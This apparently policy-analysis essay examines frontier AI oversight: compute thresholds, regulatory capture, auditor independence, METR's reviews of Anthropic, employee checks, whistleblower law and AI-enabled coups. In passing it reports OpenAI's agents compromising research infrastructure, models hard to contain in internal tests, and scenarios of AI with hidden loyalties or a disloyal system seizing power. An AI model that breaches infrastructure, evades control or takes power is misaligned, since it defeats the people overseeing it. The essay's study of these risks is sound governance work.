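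*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed compute threshold can therefore miss dangerous abilities that appear in models below it, while cheaper compute brings more harmless models above it.

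Inference compute further weakens the link between training compute and capability. With the same training compute, a model can solve problems in an hour that it can't solve in a minute. A user can also get better results by running many copies of a model and choosing the best answer. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, although OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each previous generation. Epoch AI expects training compute to grow again as more chips become available.

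Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept many of these limitations but still favour thresholds as a first filter. Training compute is easy to measure, developers know it before a model exists, and outsiders can check it to some extent. No test of dangerous abilities has all those advantages. But they say compute should determine only which models get a closer look, and the precautions should depend on the findings.

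This seems right for the most expensive models. A developer that has spent $140 million on a training run can afford the paperwork, so including a harmless model does little harm. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and a threshold alone can't prevent it. The European law handles this better, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

### Rules for companies instead of models

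*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to companies that spend a lot on AI research and development, regardless of the size of any one model. Many of the risks arise inside the company, for example when it uses an unreleased model for its own research or fails to protect its models from theft. Regulating companies also avoids having to decide when a heavily modified model becomes a new one.

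OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 supports their argument. On 20 July, after discovering that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service that training depended on. Compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, fell sharply. The restriction on Astra mentioned earlier was narrower. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on the model to more secure environments because early evidence suggested it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

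These percentages also show how small the overall effect was. If A is the compute that went to Astra-class models before the restriction and B is the compute that went to the others, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had used roughly a quarter of the total. The total fell by only about 2%. By contrast, the July shutdown had disrupted work on every model that depended on the service.

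OpenAI's rule was meant to keep Astra secure, so the company was not evading it when researchers found other uses for idle chips. The figures also cover only one week at one company. But a law intended to slow AI development would have the same problem if it restricted only one model. It would have to limit the company's total compute or restrict how it used the freed chips.

Rules that apply to companies need a threshold too. A threshold of $1 billion in yearly R&D spending would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but miss MiniMax and Z.ai, much as California's compute threshold does. A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has anything to sell.

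METR (2026) also considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than assessing a single model at its release. Such assessments are much easier with a few large companies than with hundreds of small ones.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome, because firms have more at stake in a rule than any member of the public does.

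An industry with few firms is better at influencing its regulator than one with many. Suppose a lax rule saves an industry $100 million a year and causes harm that each of 100 million people would pay $2 to avoid. The harm is twice the saving, but hardly anyone will write to a politician over $2. If there are five firms, each gains $20 million and can afford full-time lobbyists. If there are 500, each gains $200,000 and would rather let the others pay for the lobbying.

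Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole examined how a legislature could prevent this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, the legislature relies on an agency that sometimes learns something a firm would like to hide. The firm can offer the agency's officials a benefit for keeping quiet, such as a well-paid job later. In simplified form, an official reports honestly if

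s ≥ k × R

where R is what the firm gains from silence, s is the official's reward for reporting, and k is the value to the official of each dollar the firm spends on persuasion. Because favours have to be indirect, k is usually well below 1.

With k at 0.01, a firm that gains $1 million from silence could tempt an official whose reward for honesty is less than $10,000. A firm that gains $500 million could tempt anyone whose reward is less than $5 million, and most governments won't pay that much. Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce R, so firms have less to gain from hiding information. Large AI developers have a very high R because a delay of a few months to a leading model could cost them billions of dollars in sales.

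The best experimental evidence on auditors comes from a much less concentrated industry. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59% did.

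For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Audits had been dishonest even though there were many firms, and they improved once firms no longer chose and paid their own auditors and the researchers checked some of the results. Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI developers, because it requires a pool of qualified auditors and very few organisations can evaluate these developers.

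### What a regulator learns by comparing firms

A firm usually knows more than its regulator about what safety or efficiency should cost. One solution is to compare firms with each other. Andrei Shleifer worked out how in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). In its simplest form, the regulator sets each firm's price at the average cost of all the others:

p_i = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (N − 1)

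Suppose five identical water companies each spend $400 a year to supply a household. They could do it for $300, but their managers have no reason to economise. If the regulator sets each company's price at its own cost, a company that saves $100 has to cut its price by $100 and gains nothing. Shleifer's rule instead sets each company's price at the average cost of the other four. The first company to save $100 then keeps its $400 price and earns $100 per household. The price for each of the others falls to (3 × $400 + $300)/4 = $375, so they lose $25 per household until they economise too. When all five have done so, customers pay $300.

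A single company's costs can't be compared with those of others. With two companies, the comparison can easily mislead, because one may have higher costs for good reasons, such as hilly terrain. If such differences have a standard deviation of $40, the average cost of the other companies has a standard error of $40 when there are two companies in total, $20 when there are five and about $6 when there are fifty. Two companies can also agree to keep their costs high more easily than many can.

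In 1996 the British government blocked two rival bids for South West Water after its competition authority found that a merger would deprive the water regulator of a valuable comparison between companies.

An AI regulator would compare safety practices instead of prices. If four developers investigate a suspicious action by an AI agent within an hour and a fifth says it needs two days, the regulator has good reason to question the fifth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early step toward such comparisons. METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Four companies are enough for a useful comparison, but a merger between any two of them would make the comparison noticeably less useful.

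### Companies that governments hesitate to punish

In 2002 the American government prosecuted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed, which left four large auditors instead of five. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling illegal tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted a payment of $456 million and agreed not to pursue the criminal charge if the firm reformed. Many observers thought the government feared that prosecuting KPMG would leave only three large auditors.

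HSBC is a better-documented case. In 2012 it admitted that weak controls had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through the bank. It paid $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. *Too Big to Jail?* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of a congressional committee, found that Justice Department leaders had overruled prosecutors who recommended charges, partly because the leaders were worried about the financial system.

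AI developers may become just as hard to punish. Anthropic has promised about $900 billion to suppliers, some of whom have borrowed heavily to build its data centres. If a regulator banned the company from selling its models for a year, cloud companies, chipmakers and lenders could suffer losses, as could customers whose work depends on Claude. Everyone involved would know this, so the threat of a ban would not be very credible.

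The fines in American law, by contrast, are too small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would have paid for about 13 minutes of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. Europe's maximum is 3% of revenue, which would be about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone. A percentage of revenue works equally well for large and small companies, and a regulator can impose part of it without threatening the company's survival.

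### Aircraft and nuclear power

Boeing is the only large American maker of airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on Boeing's own employees to do much of the work of certifying its planes. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. Some FAA staff responsible for the certification had not known how powerful the software had become during development.

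About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work. By late 2016, the agency had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. In an internal Boeing survey obtained by congressional investigators, 39% of respondents with these duties said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, but less than a tenth of that was a criminal fine.

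Such delegation doesn't always fail, and American air travel was extremely safe under the same system. The FAA delegated work because Boeing's engineers knew more about the aircraft than FAA staff did, and because doing everything itself would have required far more people. AI regulators have the same problem, and the engineers they need can earn much more at a developer. But the Boeing case shows that delegation is dangerous when the regulator can't check the most important decisions for itself.

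The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. They can go almost anywhere on the site and attend the daily meetings. The commission limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the staff. It also publishes the same safety indicators for every reactor, which makes poor performers easy to spot.

Even so, resident inspectors missed one of the most serious problems in the industry's recent history. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Months earlier, the commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection, then let it run for several more weeks. The commission's inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's financial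 losses had strongly influenced the delay. Having inspectors at the plant did not prevent the delay, because headquarters made the decision.

American nuclear plants have nevertheless become much safer since the 1980s. Resident inspectors are only part of the reason, because the industry also set up its own inspections after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers take the ratings from these inspections into account, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even if the government does nothing. This system depends on having dozens of plants to compare.

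### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models are a test of how well an outside organisation can audit a large developer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines whether the company's models might deliberately cause a catastrophe. Its only source was the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

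The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low in July 2026, as Anthropic said. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

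METR soon had much better access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

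Two publications on 5 November drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The other publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that redactions had occurred, and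 it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR saw far more in the later work, but its readers saw a smaller share of what METR relied on. Competition explains part of this, since Anthropic would have less reason to redact if it had no close rivals. But evaluators would then have no similar developer to compare it with.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that the arrangement can work at all. Gyges points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a building with some of those employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those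 supervisors have legal authority.

METR's record so far does not suggest that it tells Anthropic what the company wants to hear. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because an honest evaluator may still have no way to make a company act on its findings.

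Legal authority is not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at comparable banks. They had found many of its weaknesses but did not force it to fix them in time.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that developers' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. In her view, evaluators should therefore publish as much evidence as possible, so outside scientists can draw their own conclusions and see which evaluators are too friendly. By that standard, the redactions in November were a serious loss, even if METR's conclusions were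 sound.

### How many firms need audits, and how many can get them

The number of firms a regulator needs to audit depends on how many have dangerous models. If only the five developers with the most compute had them, an effective regulator could be quite small. But open-weight models are only months behind the leaders' models, and after a company releases one, thousands of others can modify it on their own chips. Strict oversight of the five leaders would therefore give everyone else some time to prepare for each new capability, but it would not permanently stop others from getting it.

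The number of firms that auditors can examine depends on staff, access and methods. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which include four of the five developers with the most compute. It doesn't list the fifth, SpaceXAI, or any Chinese developer. So even in a group of five, being large and easy to find has not guaranteed a company this kind of outside review.

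Large companies also take more work to audit. METR's six embedded staff amount to about one for every 880 Anthropic employees, while the FAA had one person for every 33 Boeing employees doing certification work. This comparison overstates the difference, because most of Anthropic's employees don't make safety decisions, but six people can look closely at only a few of a company's projects.

A simple model shows how much a regulator saves when there are fewer firms. Let f be the work needed to get to know one company's systems, and V the work of checking everything the whole industry does. Then

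total work = N × f + V

Suppose auditing takes a fixed 4 person-years per developer (f), plus 60 person-years for all the developers' experiments and agents combined (V). Auditing fifty small developers would then take 260 person-years, and auditing five large ones would take 80. If the five merged into two, the work would fall only to 68, because the two companies would still run all the same experiments and agents. The regulator would also lose most of its ability to compare developers, and the two companies would be even harder to punish.

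## What is lost when few people run a large amount of compute?

A developer that replaces staff with compute has fewer people who could notice a problem, refuse an order, report to a regulator or leave in protest. How much this weakens the checks on its leaders depends mainly on two things the compute-to-staff ratio doesn't measure: how many people know what its strongest models are doing, and how many of those people the company can't do without.

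### Employees as a check

Employees see things that customers, investors and regulators don't. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. The study could only cover frauds that somebody eventually exposed, and a dangerous AI model may be harder to recognise than false accounts.

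Employees can also refuse to do the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, fewer than one in twenty, signed a letter against a project to analyse drone footage for the American military. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2024, however, Google kept a cloud contract with the Israeli government and fired about 50 employees after protests against it. Protest is more likely to work when the company can't easily replace the protesters.

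### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The following Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. One signatory, the researcher Noam Brown, warned that there would soon be "no OpenAI left to govern". The letter had about 500 signatures at first, more than 700 by the afternoon (Engadget, *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023) and 747 by the end of the day, out of 770 employees, or 97% (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

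*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The 23 people who hadn't signed the threat to leave could not have run the company. The threat was also credible because Microsoft was willing to hire everyone who had signed and owned the chips that OpenAI rented, so they could have resumed their work there. Employees who need huge amounts of compute can credibly threaten to leave together only if someone else has enough of it.

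AI agents could weaken a threat by staff to resign together. Suppose a company of 770 people needs at least 150 to keep operating. If 747 leave, the remaining 23 are too few and the company has to stop. If agents cut the minimum to 20, those 23 could carry on.

The letter shows how much power employees had, but it doesn't show that employees will use such power to protect the public. An independent review found that the board fired the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concern about AI safety. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The staff overruled the board, whose job was to restrain the chief executive.

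### Doubts about unreleased models

Three years later, employees are again at odds with some of their leaders, this time over safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who know what a release would involve told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

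OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The report is good evidence of a serious dispute, but poor evidence of how many employees share these doubts. Two dozen people would be less than half a percent of Anthropic's staff alone, and some of the sources may not have been employees. Mills also describes a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Doing so would leave fewer outsiders able to find a model's faults, so the companies' employees would matter more as a check.

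Employees who object may have no formal say in the decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. However, a safety committee of the non-profit that controls the company can halt a release. It is less clear who would make that decision at Anthropic.

### From fewer staff to seizing power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that replacing people with AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from the research organisation that published the report, identifies heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to try. The argument has four premises:

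1. Seizing and holding power now takes the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse.
2. AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, including weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.
3. AI can do the work of the people who might refuse, and its makers can build it to be loyal to particular leaders, either openly or in ways that are hard to detect.
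4. A few people could have exclusive access to such AI.

If all four are true, refusing to cooperate no longer stops a coup.

Coups have failed when the people they depended on refused to cooperate. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, civil servants refused to work for the new government and a general strike shut down the city. The coup collapsed within five days. In Moscow in August 1991, elite soldiers declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed in three days. But many successful coups have needed only a small part of the army, as long as everyone else stood aside.

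The premise about skill is already partly true. Mills reports that internal models are not yet better than people at nearly everything, but that recent advances in areas including cybersecurity and AI research have shocked researchers. Carrying out a coup, unlike planning one, also involves occupying buildings and arresting people. Until machines can do that, the plotters need soldiers or police who will follow them.

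The premise about loyalty is the most doubtful. Mills's sources describe the strongest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Leaders would be unwise to stage a coup with a model they can't control. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that this is not very reassuring. People attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI, because they couldn't easily use other people to control it at the same time, and a disloyal system might then take power for itself.

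The argument that a small group could have exclusive access to frontier AI rests partly on the cost of compute. In an interview, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson said that a frontier system needed hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Leading developers now spend billions a year on R&D compute, so cost excludes even more people than it did then. But open-weight models are only months behind, so a group relying on exclusive access would have to act before others caught up. Access can also be concentrated within a company if its leaders keep the best model from most of their staff.

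A coup therefore requires several things that have not happened yet. But a company's leaders can more easily release an unsafe model or conceal an accident if they depend on fewer people, and AI only has to replace the company's own staff to make this easier. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were already running for the equivalent of several workdays per researcher each day.

### Ratio, headcount or access

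So far, though, frontier developers have been hiring quickly. Anthropic's workforce nearly tripled in the year to September 2026, while its compute-to-staff ratio fell and then rose. Much of that movement came from changes in share values and chip rental prices, which have no obvious effect on whether an engineer can refuse an order.

Headcount is a somewhat better guide, but it includes salespeople and accountants who may never see an unreleased model. As it grows, the hypothetical developer below restricts access to its strongest model.

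| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Staff cost | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Compute-to-staff ratio | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Employees | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Employees with access to the strongest model | 400 | 40 |

The number of people who could notice something wrong with the strongest model has fallen by 90%, even though the lower compute-to-staff ratio and larger workforce both suggest that people have become more important.

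Access determines who can notice and report a problem, but whether a refusal stops anything depends on the company's rules. Suppose five engineers can start a training run and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing a dangerous order. If any one of them can start it alone, the order is blocked only if all five refuse, and the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five have to approve, one refusal is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The compute-to-staff ratio, the headcount and the number of people with access are the same in both cases.

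Whether a walkout works depends on how many people the company can't replace in time. They may include a cloud engineer who has never used the strongest model. For outsiders to judge how strong a check employees are, developers would have to report access, approval rules and staffing minimums separately.

### Leaks and thefts

Fewer insiders can also make a company safer, because each person with access might steal a model or pass secrets to a competitor or foreign government. If n people have access and each independently has a probability p of acting, the probability that at least one acts is

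1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The same formula applies to reporting a danger and to stealing. The table assumes that each person has a 1% chance of reporting a given danger and a 0.1% chance of stealing something important.

| People with access | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |

On these invented figures, going from 1,000 people to 100 removes most of the risk of theft and keeps most of the chance of a report. Going from 100 to ten removes most of the remaining chance of a report but reduces the risk of theft by much less. The real loss could be greater, because leaders who choose only ten people can choose the ones least likely to object.

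In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. His job gave him access to confidential files, so tighter limits on access might have prevented the theft.

A case at OpenAI supports the argument less clearly. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the authorities charged an engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room, which officials described as an attempt to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI found the device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026)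 reports that prosecutors allege the engineer had no authority to enter the room or join meetings there. If the allegations are true, restricting who could attend the meetings was not enough to keep a recording device out of the room, although a smaller workforce would have meant fewer people in the building.

Another reply is that AI can take over some of the reviewing that employees do. OpenAI's agents have done well at checking training runs, and an AI reviewer can read every record and has no career to protect. But the company's leaders choose the reviewer, write its instructions and decide who sees its findings. An AI reviewer can make up for lost staff only if it also reports to someone those leaders don't control, such as an outside auditor.

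### Legal protection for employees who report

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly.

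These protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to the press, as Mills's sources did.

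The EU AI Act relies on the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the Act since August 2026. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and suppliers' workers as well as employees. It also protects someone who goes public if earlier reports brought no suitable action or the danger is imminent. But it covers breaches of the law, so it may not protect someone who reports a lawful but dangerous decision. It also probably does little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

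Employees can lose a lot by speaking up even when the law protects them. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could identify the employee who reported the fraud, that person said they had been fired, quit under pressure or been given different duties. At Anthropic, share awards came to about $200,000 per employee in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and someone who loses their job usually loses any awards they have not yet earned.

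Rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. In American health care, people who expose fraud against the government can receive part of the money it recovers. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the European directive offers such a reward.

### Votes for Anthropic's employees

Employees at Anthropic also have a limited vote. The company's prospectus creates a separate class of shares, Class E, for employees other than the seven co-founders. These shares give holders no claim on profits and a vote only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections.

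Class E shares don't give employees a seat on the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, and the co-founders control 50.1% of that vote through a single share. In Germany, employees of companies with more than 2,000 workers elect half of the supervisory board, though the shareholders' side can break a tie.

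Employees who own ordinary shares have little influence in the general vote. If they held a tenth of the ordinary shares, they would have about 5% of the vote. Their shares would count for more if the co-founders disagreed, because the founders' 50.1% follows the split among ordinary shareholders when most of the founders can't agree (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

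The Class E vote may matter most in a dispute between the founders and the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders can't do this alone, the employees can protect the trust by refusing to support them. But the employees could also side with popular founders, much as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. If agents replaced most of Anthropic's employees, the few who remained would presumably make that choice.
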